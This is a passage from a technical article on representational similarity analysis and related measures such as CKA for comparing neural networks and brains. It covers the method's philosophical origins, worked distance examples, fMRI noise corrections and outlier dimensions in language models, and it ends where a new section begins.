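# Representational similarity analysis, and whether similarity can be measured independently of the model under study

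## What representational similarity analysis measures and why independence is in question

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the internal activity of two systems that receive the same inputs. These may be two artificial neural networks, two brains, or a network and a brain. An analyst shows both systems the same images, sentences or sounds, measures how similar each system's activity is for every pair of inputs, and then checks how closely the two sets of similarities agree. The result is usually a single number, often a correlation. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed the method in *Representational similarity analysis* as a way to connect brain recordings, behavioural measurements and computational models. Machine-learning researchers now use it and related methods to study whether networks with different designs come to organise information in similar ways.

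It is partly true that the similarity score describes a relation between two systems independently of incidental facts about either one, such as the number or order of its units. Understanding where this fails requires knowing what the method was designed to avoid.

### The problem of matching units

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers. When the network receives an image, each unit in a layer takes on a number, called its activation. The list of these numbers is the layer's representation of that image. The list is a vector, so a list of 512 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 512 axes. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes brain areas in the same way, with one axis for each neuron and a point for the activity of the whole population at a given moment. In this usage, "representation" means only recorded activity,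 whether or not the rest of the system uses it.

Suppose a photograph of a dog produces 512 numbers in a network layer and 80 firing rates in a patch of monkey cortex. We can't meaningfully subtract one list from the other, because they have different lengths and nothing pairs unit 17 with neuron 17. Equal lengths wouldn't solve the problem, since two copies of one network, trained on the same data from different random starting values, generally end up with their units in different roles. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) adds another mismatch, because it records from small blocks of tissue called voxels, each of which pools the activity of many neurons.

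One solution is to fit a mapping, such as a regression that predicts each neuron's activity from the activations of the network's units. Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that this can be difficult and generally requires a separate set of experimental data. A fitted mapping also measures prediction, while RSA measures geometry. The neuroscientist Alex Williams explains this distinction in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*. If one system predicts another well, it carries the information needed to reconstruct the other, but the reverse may not be true. A good geometric match means that the two systems organise the information the same way, so the relation is always symmetric.

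### Comparing relations instead of responses

The idea behind RSA is older than the method. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked people to judge how similar the shapes of US states were, in one condition from the names alone and in another from drawn outlines. The two sets of judgments agreed closely. Shepard and Chipman argued for a "second-order isomorphism", in which the relations among internal representations mirror the relations among the shapes. States with similar outlines have similar internal representations, but the representation of Colorado need not itself be rectangular. Shimon Edelman took this further in 1998, arguing that representing a set of objects is the same thing as representing the similarities between them.

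Comparing distances between responses avoids the problem of matching units across systems. A network's response to a dog and a brain's response to a dog have no common scale, but the distance between the dog and cat responses is one number in each system. Differences in the systems' size, material and wiring don't make that number harder to compute. Kriegeskorte and Kievit call this the "representational dissimilarity trick".

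### The procedure on four inputs

This example uses four photographs, of a dog, a cat, a car and a truck, and two very small systems. One is a network layer with two units, and the other is a brain area in which an experimenter records three neurons. All the numbers are invented.

| Input | Network layer (2 units) | Brain area (3 neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 1 | 8, 1, 2 |
| Cat | 1, 6 | 7, 3, 2 |
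| Car | 13, 1 | 2, 7, 5 |
| Truck | 13, 6 | 1, 7, 8 |

After these responses are recorded, the next step is to compute the distance between the responses to every pair of inputs, separately within each system. The example uses straight-line distance. Kriegeskorte and Kievit mention one minus the correlation between the two responses as a popular alternative, and the choice matters. For the dog and the cat in the network, the responses differ by 0 on one unit and by 5 on the other, so the distance is 5. For the dog and the truck, the differences are 12 and 5, so the distance is the square root of 144 + 25, which is 13.

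The representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM, is a square table of these distances, with the inputs along both sides. The diagonal is all zeros because each response is at distance zero from itself. The table is symmetric because the distance from dog to cat is the same as the distance from cat to dog, so either triangle alone contains all the information. For *n* inputs, that is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances, or six for four inputs and 4,950 for a hundred.

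| Pair | Distance in network | Distance in brain area |
|---|---|---|
| Dog–cat | 5 | 2.2 |
| Dog–car | 12 | 9.0 |
| Dog–truck | 13 | 11.0 |
| Cat–car | 13 | 7.1 |
| Cat–truck | 12 | 9.4 |
| Car–truck | 5 | 3.2 |

The last step is to correlate the two columns of distances, so the calculation never pairs a unit with a neuron. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0.92. Many researchers prefer a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, because they have no reason to expect distances in a network to be proportional to distances in a brain. The rank correlation for the same six pairs is 0.72.

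Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, use such a table to see which distinctions between inputs a system emphasises and which it plays down. Here both systems place the animals close together, the vehicles close together, and the two groups far apart. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a standard check, which is to shuffle the input labels in one system and see how often a meaningless pairing scores as well as the true one. Four labels have 24 possible orders. Eight of these, including the true one, score 0.92 or higher, and they are exactly the eight that keep dog and cat together as one pair and car and truck together as the other. The remaining sixteen all give negative correlations. The score of 0.92 therefore comes from the shared split between animals and vehicles and barely reflects anything finer. Real studies use many more inputs,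 which makes chance agreement much less likely, but a single coarse division can dominate a large RDM in the same way.

### The dispute over meaning

The correlation of distances was used in a philosophical argument before it became a tool of neuroscience. Encouraged by the neural networks of the 1980s, Paul Churchland proposed that a brain represents the world by positions in the space of its own neural activity. On this view, a person's concept of a dog is a region in that space, and we can compare two people's concepts by comparing their positions. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore replied in the early 1990s that this works only if the two people have the same space. No two people do, because their neurons, wiring and experiences differ. Churchland had hoped to replace sameness of meaning, which philosophers had found very hard to define, with similarity of meaning. Fodor and Lepore objected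 that similarity across different spaces is no better defined than sameness.

Laakso and Cottrell treated this as a technical problem and solved it, first in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) and then in a longer article, *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000). They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, using between 1 and 96 input units, and gave each network a single hidden layer (between input and output) of 1 to 10 units. For each trained network, they computed the distance between the hidden-layer responses to the two samples in every pair, then ranked the pairs from nearest to farthest. They scored the agreement between two networks' rankings from −1 to +1.

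Agreement was high among networks with three or more hidden units, regardless of the encoding or the exact number of units, but not among networks with only one or two. Comparing the input encodings in the same way did not give high scores, so the agreement between networks did not simply reflect similarity already present in their inputs. Apart from details of the distance and the statistic, this method is RSA, used ten years before Kriegeskorte and colleagues published it under that name.

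Churchland welcomed Laakso and Cottrell's result in 1998 as a decisive answer to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) that it addressed a different question. Laakso and Cottrell had shown how to compare neural spaces with different numbers of axes, where each axis is a neuron. In a semantic space, each axis is a property, such as hardness or animacy, and a concept's position represents how far the thinker takes the thing to have each property. Fodor and Lepore argue that being able to compare neural spaces does not mean we can compare semantic spaces with different axes, and that similarity across such semantic spaces remains "undefined".

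Fodor and Lepore imagine two people who agree on where rocks fall on the scales from hard to soft, from black to white and from heavy to light. One of them also has a scale for animacy and believes that rocks are much more animate than turtles. Their concepts of a rock coincide on the shared scales, yet few would call them the same concept. The weights given to the scales are also a problem. Two people may agree that literacy matters in judging both philosophers and engineers, while one thinks it matters mostly for philosophers and the other mostly for engineers. Fodor and Lepore see no principle for converting this disagreement into an amount of dissimilarity. They add that even the neural comparison is less secure than it looks, because what a pattern of activity does depends on the rest of the brain. A pattern that triggers flight in a small brain may trigger nothing when the same neurons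 are part of a larger one.

Some of these objections do not count against Laakso and Cottrell. Their experiment shows that spaces with different numbers of axes can be compared, at least when the spaces are neural. A defender of Churchland also need not assume that each unit stands for one property. If meaning depends on how a network groups its inputs, adding a unit need not add a dimension of meaning, because a layer with four units and a layer with nine can sort colours into the same five groups. Since Laakso and Cottrell compared only networks that had learned the same task from the same samples, a close match of distances is decent evidence that the groups stand for the same things. A poor match is weaker evidence of a difference, since two networks could form identical groups but place them at different distances from one another.

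Two parts of the objection are left standing, and both carry over to RSA.

Two systems can have the same distances between their responses while responding to different properties of the inputs. In the supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues illustrate this with two people who each place a dog at "small" on one axis and "medium" on another. For one person the axes are size and speed, and for the other they are usefulness and furriness. The positions match, but the two people think of dogs quite differently. Churchland's 1998 account might help here, because it tied the meaning of a point to its causal relations with the outside world as well as to its place among other points. But Fodor and Lepore argued that if causal links to red things are enough to give a redness axis its meaning,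 then causal links to dogs should be enough for the concept of a dog, and it is unclear what the geometry adds. A matching RDM therefore does not establish that two systems encode the same properties of their inputs, and drawing that conclusion requires other evidence.

The other part concerns weights. A distance adds up differences along many axes, so any RDM already includes some weighting of those axes. Fodor and Lepore asked what could justify one weighting of semantic dimensions over another. RSA in its basic form takes its weights from the size of the activations, so a unit whose values range widely counts for more than one whose values barely change. The correlation cannot show whether that weighting reflects something about how the system works or only the scale on which it stores a quantity.

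### Three senses of independence

People who call a similarity score independent of the model may mean that it does not depend on the model's internal coordinates, that it does not depend on the model's size or the amount of data, or that it does not depend on the analyst's choice of inputs and layers. A score can have one of these properties and lack the others.

RSA was designed to be independent of a network's internal coordinates, and it achieves much of that independence. Swapping the two units of the network in the example leaves all six distances unchanged, as does rotating the four points about any centre. Doubling every activation doubles every distance, which doesn't affect a correlation. But multiplying only the second unit's activations by four does change the correlation, even if the next layer divides that unit's values by four before using them, so that the network's outputs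 stay exactly the same. The distance from dog to cat grows from 5 to 20 while the distance from dog to car stays at 12, so the dog is now nearer to the car than to the cat. The correlation with the brain area falls from 0.92 to −0.24.

How much this matters depends on what the score should track. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, hold that an ideal description of a brain area would be unaffected by individual peculiarities that make no computational difference. The stretch might well make a computational difference in a brain, because neurons are noisy. If the noise stays the same while the gap between two responses widens, other areas can tell the responses apart more reliably. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries*, accordingly treat the distance matrix as a summary of what a linear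 decoder, a simple weighted read-out, could extract from the activity. In a noiseless network whose next layer undoes the stretch, it is hard to name anything that has changed except the score. A measure that ignores the stretch therefore seems useful for comparing networks, but could discard real information when comparing brains.

A similarity score also should not rise merely because the systems have more units or because the analyst showed them fewer inputs. In the earlier example, which had only four inputs, a third of all possible pairings scored at least 0.92. To interpret a score, we need to know what unrelated systems of the same size would get, and a raw correlation doesn't tell us that. This is especially important for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the 2024 claim that increasingly capable models converge on one shared representation of reality. Its supporters compare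 models of different sizes and look for similarity that rises with capability. If the score itself changes with size, some or all of that rise could come from the measurement.

The score also depends on which images the analyst chooses. Replacing the car and the truck in the example with a wolf and a fox would remove the division that produced nearly all of the agreement, and the new score could not be predicted from the old one. Dujmović and colleagues showed a large effect of this kind in networks that had learned to classify images by a planted cue, ignoring the objects in them. When the test images contained a cue whose layout suited the comparison, these networks matched the score that normally trained networks reached against recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in object recognition. Without the cue, their scores were low.

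The choice of layer raises a similar difficulty. A modern network has dozens of layers, each with its own RDM, so an analyst who reports the best match between a network and a brain area, or between two networks, is reporting the largest of many numbers. Schütt and colleagues address part of this problem by resampling both subjects and inputs to estimate how much a result would vary with new ones from the same populations. Resampling helps guard against an unlucky sample, but it doesn't help when the choice of population is itself questionable, such as when a study draws conclusions about vision in general from images of single objects on plain backgrounds.

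## How the distance between two responses is chosen

The result can depend heavily on which distance the analyst picks. In the example with four photographs, the straight-line distances in the network and in the brain area had a correlation of 0.92. Measuring the angle between responses instead, using the same activations, gives a correlation of 0.13. The network's responses to the dog (1, 1) and the truck (13, 6) lie in similar directions from the origin, so by angle the truck is the dog's nearest neighbour.

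### Lengths

A norm is a rule that gives a vector a length. To get a distance from it, the analyst subtracts one response from the other, unit by unit, and takes the length of the difference. City-block distance, or L1, is the sum of the absolute differences. Euclidean distance, or L2, is the straight-line distance used in the photograph example, and equals the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Maximum distance, or L-infinity, is the largest absolute difference on any unit.

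These rules differ in how many small differences make up for one large one. The point (3, 3) is farther from the origin than (5, 0) under L1 (6 against 5), but nearer under L2 (4.24 against 5) and L-infinity (3 against 5). The rules diverge more in larger layers. A difference of 1 on each of 100 units has the same length as a difference on a single unit of 100 under L1, 10 under L2, and 1 under L-infinity.

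The norms also differ in how much they depend on the individual units. If we rotate both points by 45 degrees about the origin, their Euclidean lengths stay at 4.24 and 5. Their L1 lengths become 4.24 and 7.07, and their L-infinity lengths become 4.24 and 3.54, so the rotation reverses which point is nearer under both norms. An analyst who uses L1 or L-infinity therefore assumes that single units matter. That is reasonable for neurons, which are separate cells with their own firing rates. It is harder to defend for two network layers that hold the same arrangement of inputs in rotated coordinates, because L1 would make them look different when Euclidean distance would not.

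### Angles

Cosine distance depends only on the directions of the two responses. The analyst multiplies the responses unit by unit, adds up the products, divides the sum by both Euclidean lengths and subtracts the result from 1. Responses that point the same way are at distance 0, perpendicular ones at 1 and opposite ones at 2. For correlation distance, the analyst subtracts each response's average over the units before calculating the cosine distance.

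Take three responses: a = (1, 2, 3), b = (10, 20, 30) and c = (3, 2, 1).

| Distance | From a to b | From a to c |
|---|---|---|
| City-block (L1) | 54 | 4 |
| Euclidean (L2) | 33.7 | 2.83 |
| Maximum (L-infinity) | 27 | 2 |
| Cosine | 0 | 0.29 |
| Correlation | 0 | 2 |

Response b is response a with every activation multiplied by ten, so cosine and correlation treat them as identical. Response c has the same three values as a in reverse order. It is as far from a as possible by correlation, but much closer to a than b is by Euclidean distance. Whether a is better grouped with b or with c depends on what a strong response means in the system. If b is the response to a brighter copy of the same picture and the analyst is interested in shape, it makes sense to ignore the difference in length. But if the system encodes brightness through its overall level of activity, cosine and correlation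 discard that information.

According to slides from a 2014 RSA workshop at the MRC CBU, a neuroscience unit in Cambridge, shifts in baseline don't affect Euclidean distance, and differences in scale don't affect correlation distance. A shift in baseline can mean adding the same vector to every response, which doesn't change Euclidean distances, or adding one number to all the units of a single response, which doesn't change that response's correlation distances. Either shift can change cosine distances, because they depend on where the origin lies. This explains the drop to 0.13 in the photograph example, where all the activations are positive and so all the responses lie to one side of the origin. If we subtract each unit's average over the four photographs, in both systems, before computing cosine distances, the correlation between the two systems rises to 0.98.

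Correlation distance depends on coordinates in a way that is easier to miss. If we reverse the sign of the first unit in all three responses, the Euclidean and cosine distances do not change, but the correlation distance from a to c falls from 2 to 0.09, even though a network's next layer could undo the reversal. Correlation distance subtracts each response's average over units, which singles out the direction in which all units rise together. That direction is meaningful only if "higher" means the same thing on every unit. It does for firing rates, but in many network layers the sign of a unit is arbitrary.

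### Noise

Brain recordings are noisy, and neighbouring voxels often share their noise. Mahalanobis distance measures a difference relative to that noise. The analyst estimates a covariance matrix, Σ, which records the variance of each voxel's noise and how much the noise in each pair of voxels varies together. If δ is the difference between two responses, the squared distance is δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. For example, suppose two voxels have noise of variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same Euclidean length, 1.41, but their Mahalanobis lengths are 1.05 and 3.16. The second difference is much easier to detect because noise often moves both voxels in the same direction and rarely in opposite directions.

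Mahalanobis distance stays the same if a recording device amplifies one channel's signal and noise together, and it grows if the signal alone becomes stronger. This suits the view that distances summarize what a linear decoder can read from the responses. Schütt and colleagues note that this view holds only if the analyst first transforms the responses so that the noise is equal in all directions. An ordinary network gives the same activations every time it receives the same input, so it has no noise covariance to estimate. An analyst can use the covariance of the responses across inputs instead, but the distance then measures how unusual a difference is among the chosen inputs, not how easily a later stage could detect it.

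Noise inflates measured distances even after a correction for the shape of the noise. On a given voxel, let the true difference between two responses be δ and the error in the measured difference be ε. The squared measured difference is δ² + 2δε + ε². The middle term averages out to zero because the error is as often positive as negative, but the last term has a positive average because squares cannot be negative. If each response has noise of variance 1 on each of 100 voxels, noise adds about 200 to the squared distance, so two responses that are truly identical would appear to be about 14 apart.

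Cross-validation removes this bias by using two independent measurements, usually from separate scanning runs. The analyst multiplies the difference found in one run by the difference found in the other, so ε² becomes the product of two unrelated errors, which averages to zero. Suppose two responses are truly identical, and the measured differences on three voxels are (0.5, −1.0, 0.3) in the first run and (−0.2, 0.6, 0.4) in the second. The ordinary squared distances are 1.34 and 0.56. The cross-validated estimate is −0.10 − 0.60 + 0.12, or −0.58. Without negative values, the estimates for identical responses could not average to zero. A distance can't strictly be negative, so Schütt and colleagues prefer the word "dissimilarity".

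The cross-validated Mahalanobis estimator, or crossnobis, combines the two corrections. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the differences between the two responses in each of two runs, the estimator is δ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹δ₂, averaged over all pairs of runs. In *Representational models*, Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte point out that it is unbiased only if the analyst estimates the noise covariance, Σ, correctly.

An equal bias in every squared distance would do little harm to RSA, because adding a constant to all of them changes neither their order nor their Pearson correlation with another set. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, in *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements*, say that classical RSA relied on rank correlation for this kind of robustness. But the bias is often unequal. Schütt and colleagues warn that when some inputs are measured with more noise than others, or when the errors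 for some pairs are correlated, the structure of the experiment can appear in the RDM as if it belonged to the representation. For instance, if an experimenter always shows the dog and the cat close together in time, a slow drift in the scanner adds nearly the same error to both responses. The error cancels in their difference, so the two animals look more alike than they should. Cross-validation helps only to the extent that errors in different runs are independent, so it would not remove a drift that follows the same schedule in every run.

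*Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (Walther and colleagues, 2016) provides the main evidence for preferring crossnobis. It used simulations and four fMRI datasets to compare Euclidean distance, Mahalanobis distance, correlation distance, and the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell two responses apart. The distances were substantially more reliable than classifier accuracy. Accuracy counts only whether each answer is right or wrong, ignoring how near the response was to the classifier's decision boundary, and that boundary is misplaced when all the responses shift between runs. Correcting for shared noise made all the measures more reliable. That last finding may not generalize. Ritchie and colleagues (2022) retested it on three more fMRI datasets and titled their paper *The unreliable influence of multivariate noise normalization on the reliability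 of neural dissimilarity*. A reliable distance can still be distorted, so the case for cross-validation rests more on the algebra, which guarantees a meaningful zero.

*Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (2025) used crossnobis distance, an unbiased, continuous measure, to compare brain responses to different fingers. A classifier could already distinguish these responses with nearly perfect accuracy, so its accuracy had no room to show finer differences. The study computed each distance by multiplying the differences between two fingers in one session by their differences in another, over 36 pairings of runs. The distance is large only if the same pattern separates the fingers in both sessions, so it measures how stable the representation is over time.

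### Subtracting the average from voxel patterns

Correlation distance has been the most popular choice in fMRI research. Computing it involves subtracting the average over voxels, which happens to correct a distortion that voxels create.

A voxel's signal is roughly a weighted sum of many neurons' activity, with no negative weights. Suppose we record 100 neurons' responses to two pairs of images. In the first pair, every neuron's response is 1 unit higher for the same image. In the second pair, half of the neurons respond 1 unit more to one image, and the other half respond 1 unit more to the other. The Euclidean distance between the neural responses is 10 for both pairs. Now suppose each voxel gives each neuron a random weight between 0 and 1. For the first pair, the neurons' differences add up to about 50 in each voxel. For the second pair, they mostly cancel, leaving a difference of typically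 about 3 in either direction. The squared distance for the first pair is therefore about 300 times that for the second when measured from voxels, although the two are equal when measured from neurons.

More generally, suppose the weights are independent random draws with mean *m* and variance *s*². The expected squared difference in one voxel is then

*s*² × (the sum of the squared neural differences) + *m*² × (the sum of the neural differences)².

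The first term is proportional to the true squared distance between the neural responses. The second appears only because the weights are positive on average, and it exaggerates any change in the overall level of activity.

Subtracting each voxel pattern's own average from it removes the second term. The first pair of images, which differ in overall activity, still have a nonzero distance afterwards because the voxels weight the neurons unequally. The differences in individual voxels are scattered around 50 for the first pair and around 0 for the second, with a standard deviation of about 2.9 in both cases. The subtraction leaves only this scatter, so the distance is again the same for both pairs, as it was among the neurons.

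The weights in real voxels are not independent. In the primary visual cortex, neurons tuned to the same edge orientation form narrow columns, while tuning for location forms a map that spans the whole area. Pooling within a voxel therefore cancels differences in orientation much more than differences in location, and subtracting the average cannot restore those differences. The argument for subtracting the average also doesn't apply to recordings from single neurons or to network units. Their activity hasn't been pooled, so there is no distortion to correct, and the subtraction removes a real part of the difference between responses.

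Correlation distance also divides each response by its spread, and this second step has no such justification. It makes weak responses misleading. Two images that barely activate a region might produce the patterns (0.1, −0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, −0.1), which could easily be only noise. Their correlation distance is 1.5, and their Euclidean distance is 0.24. Two strong responses, (10, 20, 30) and (10, 25, 25), have a correlation distance of 0.13 and a Euclidean distance of 7.07. By correlation, the weak responses are eleven times as far apart as the strong ones, although no decoder could reliably tell the weak ones apart if they are noise. For fMRI, then, it makes more sense to subtract the average and compute a Euclidean or crossnobis distance without dividing by the spread.

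### A few very large dimensions in language models

Researchers who study language models have mostly used cosine similarity, which can be dominated by a few units (called dimensions in this literature) with enormous values. For example, the responses (1, 2, 100) and (2, −1, 100) have a cosine similarity of 0 on their first two dimensions, but 0.9995 when the third is included. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves more generally, for image-processing networks, that the directions of two vectors converge as a large entry they share grows, whatever their other entries are. Correlation distance has the same problem, because subtracting the average over units still leaves the large entry far above the rest.

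Euclidean distance works well in this example because the two values of 100 cancel. It fails if the large dimension also varies a lot between inputs, because that variation then outweighs the differences in the other dimensions.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found both problems in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, language models with 768 dimensions per layer. They took 500,000 random pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculated how much each dimension contributed to the pairs' cosine similarity. In two late layers of XLNet, one dimension accounted for about 99% of the average similarity.

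A high average similarity need not matter for RSA, because adding a constant to every similarity would not change the correlation between RDMs. So Timkey and van Schijndel also removed the largest dimensions and checked whether the same pairs of tokens remained similar. In layer 11 of BERT, the similarities computed without the top dimension explained less than 5% of the variance in the original ones. In the last layer of GPT-2, removing one dimension left 82% explained, and removing three left 23%. An RDM built from these layers would mostly describe one to three of the 768 dimensions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, setting these dimensions to zero barely changed the predicted words. The dimensions' values depended heavily on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text.

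The correction that worked best was to standardise each dimension, by subtracting its mean over a large sample of tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this against four collections of human judgments of word similarity. Standardising brought the models closer to the human judgments in nearly all layers, but not in the early layers of BERT. After this correction, the last layers matched human judgments about as well as the middle layers or better, which overturned an earlier conclusion that the last layers lose information about word meaning. Subtracting the mean without dividing did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions varied too much.

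Standardised distances don't depend on the scale of each dimension in the model. They do depend on the sample used to compute the means and standard deviations, so the distance between the same two responses can change when the analyst uses a different set of texts. Standardising also gives every dimension the same weight, including those that hardly vary and may contain no information the model uses.

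Newer models often have the same problem, but to very different degrees. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) measured how similar the direction separating negated from affirmative sentences is across English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese in six recent models. In the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, the average cosine similarity between languages was 0.96, but a single dimension made up between 84% and 93% of the squared length of these directions. Setting this dimension to zero lowered the similarity to 0.64 and 0.67. In the smallest Gemma model, the same correction raised the similarity from 0.54 to 0.64, because the dimension was large in some languages and small in others. In two Qwen models and a Llama model, removing the largest dimension changed the similarity by at most 0.002. After the correction, all six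 models had similarities between 0.64 and 0.68, so the apparent differences between them had come almost entirely from one dimension per model.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the dominant dimension mattered to the models' behaviour. Adding the negation direction to a Gemma model's activations makes it insert a "not" into its translation, and subtracting the direction makes the model leave one out. Without the dominant dimension, the success rates changed by less than one percentage point on average. This agrees with what Timkey and van Schijndel found for GPT-2 and XLNet.

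Whether the problem arises also depends on which tokens are measured. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) reports that the first token in a text has an extremely long activation vector in Llama. This distorts Euclidean distances between tokens but not cosine distances, which ignore length. If the analyst averages over all the tokens in a text to get a single response, however, the first token dominates the average, and cosine distances are distorted too. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) initially averaged this way and got cosine similarities of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, including random pairs. Leaving out the first token solved the problem.

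The choice of tokens may also explain why two papers disagree about Llama. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that activations reach about 8,000 in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, and that models with small activations like Llama's spread their variance over hundreds of directions at every depth. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports variance concentrated in very few directions in the middle layers of all eight models tested, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Including first tokens in the sample would tend to concentrate the variance, so the results could differ because only the second paper included them.

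Some large dimensions contribute to a model's predictions and are not artefacts. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer of eight models and found between 4 and 38 dimensions per model, out of several thousand, that had extreme values on at least half of all inputs. Setting these to zero reduced the accuracy of next-word prediction from 49.9% to 32.2% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B, while removing the same number of random dimensions had almost no effect. In most of the models, the large dimensions raise the probability of very common words such as "the". OPT-13B and Gemma-9B were exceptions and lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. Macocco and colleagues distinguish these dimensions from the even larger activations that appear on a few particular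 tokens, mostly in middle layers. An analyst who suppresses large dimensions in the last layer may therefore be removing something the model relies on, and can find out only by testing the effect on the model's output.

Analysts often apply a standard correction without such a test. For example, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) caps all activations at the 95th percentile of absolute values and scales each response to length 1 before computing similarities. Trained classifiers are much less sensitive to these decisions. *LLM Microscope* (2025) trained classifiers on a model's activations with and without standardising them and found almost identical performance. A classifier can learn a small weight for a dimension with large values, whereas the model's scales and the analyst's corrections determine how much each dimension counts in a distance.

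## How two systems are compared, and what each measure ignores

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes more than thirty measures that turn two systems' responses to the same inputs into one score. The measures differ mainly in their invariances, which are the changes to a representation that leave the score unaltered. Klabunde and colleagues argue that a measure should ignore exactly those changes that leave a representation equivalent for the purpose at hand. Ignoring fewer makes equivalent representations look different, while ignoring more makes different representations look the same.

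The changes that matter most here are rotation (taken to include reflecting the points or reordering the units), uniform scaling, and invertible linear maps. An invertible linear map replaces each unit with a weighted sum of the old units, and a second map can undo it. Multiplying the second unit's activations by four, as in the four-photograph example, is one such map. Unlike rotation and uniform scaling, these maps can change the ratios between Euclidean distances.

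In the formulas below, X and Y are the two systems' tables of activations, with one row per input and one column per unit. The analyst has centred both tables by subtracting each unit's average over the inputs from that unit's column. The length of a table, written ‖X‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

### Comparing tables of distances or inner products

Which changes affect RDM correlation, the last step of standard RSA, depends on both the distance and the correlation used. With Euclidean distance, rotating or uniformly scaling a representation does not change the score, but with correlation distance, rotation can change it. A rank (Spearman) correlation is also unaffected by any change that keeps the distances in the same order. In the photograph example, squaring every distance lowers the Pearson correlation from 0.92 to 0.86, while the rank correlation stays at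 0.72.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to compare neural networks. Linear CKA uses inner products instead of distances. For each pair of inputs, the analyst multiplies the two centred responses unit by unit and adds up the products. In the example network, the centred responses are (−6, −2.5) to the dog and (−6, 2.5) to the cat, so their inner product is 36 − 6.25, or 29.75. The dog and the truck have an inner product of −42.25. The full table is K = XXᵀ for one system and L = YYᵀ for the other, and

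CKA = (the sum of K_ij × L_ij over all i and j) / (‖K‖ × ‖L‖).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is treated as one long vector. For linear CKA it lies between 0 and 1, and is 0.95 for the example network and brain area. Comparing units instead of inputs, with ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖), gives the same number. Statisticians had used the formula since at least 1976 under the name "RV coefficient".

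Kernel CKA replaces the inner product with another similarity function. The usual choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the Euclidean distance between two responses and σ is a bandwidth that the analyst sets. Pairs much farther apart than σ get a similarity near zero, so a small bandwidth makes the score depend mostly on which inputs are close together. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance so that uniform scaling doesn't change the score. They found that RBF and linear kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments.

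### When RSA and CKA are the same

Neuroscientists mostly use RSA and machine-learning researchers mostly use CKA, but the two methods are closely related. *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) shows that they give the same score if RSA uses squared Euclidean distances, centres the RDMs and compares them by cosine similarity.

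The squared distance between inputs i and j is K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij, where K_ij is their inner product. Centring a table means subtracting each row's average and each column's average, then adding back the overall average. K_ii is constant along a row and K_jj is constant down a column, so centring removes both. That leaves the centred table of inner products, multiplied by −2. Both systems' tables have this factor, so it cancels in the cosine.

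Most published RSA scores do not meet these conditions, and centring can change the score. Suppose two systems each have a single unit, with values −1, 1 and 0 for three inputs in the first system and 1, 1 and −2 in the second. The squared distances are then 4, 1 and 1 in the first and 0, 9 and 9 in the second. CKA is 0 because the two units are uncorrelated. The cosine between the uncentred RDMs is 1/3. The Pearson correlation between the distances is −1 because the pair that is farthest apart in one system is closest together in the other. Pearson correlation subtracts only one overall average from each list of distances, which is not equivalent to centring rows and columns.

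Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, notes that no arrangement of three points in a plane can bring the uncentred cosine below 1/3. Centring gives the scale a usable zero, although Williams leaves open whether analysts should always do it. The equivalence proof extends to kernel CKA. With the RBF kernel, K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij equals 2 − 2K_ij, which grows with distance and then levels off. Kernel CKA is therefore closely related to Lin and Kriegeskorte's topological form of RSA, in which the analyst flattens large distances before comparing RDMs. The equivalence does not cover rank correlation.

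On real data, the variants can agree closely. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) measured alignment across many brain regions during scene perception. Replacing Pearson with rank correlation gave regional scores that correlated with the original ones at 0.99, and CKA gave scores that correlated with them at 0.91. CKA gave relatively higher alignment in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a region that responds to objects and bodies, and lower alignment in early visual areas. The study attributes this to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant directions. Switching between measures that correlate at 0.91 would rarely change the overall pattern across regions, but it could change which of two regions looks more like a model.

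### Fitting one system to the other

Other measures first find the best match between the systems' units and then ask how good it is.

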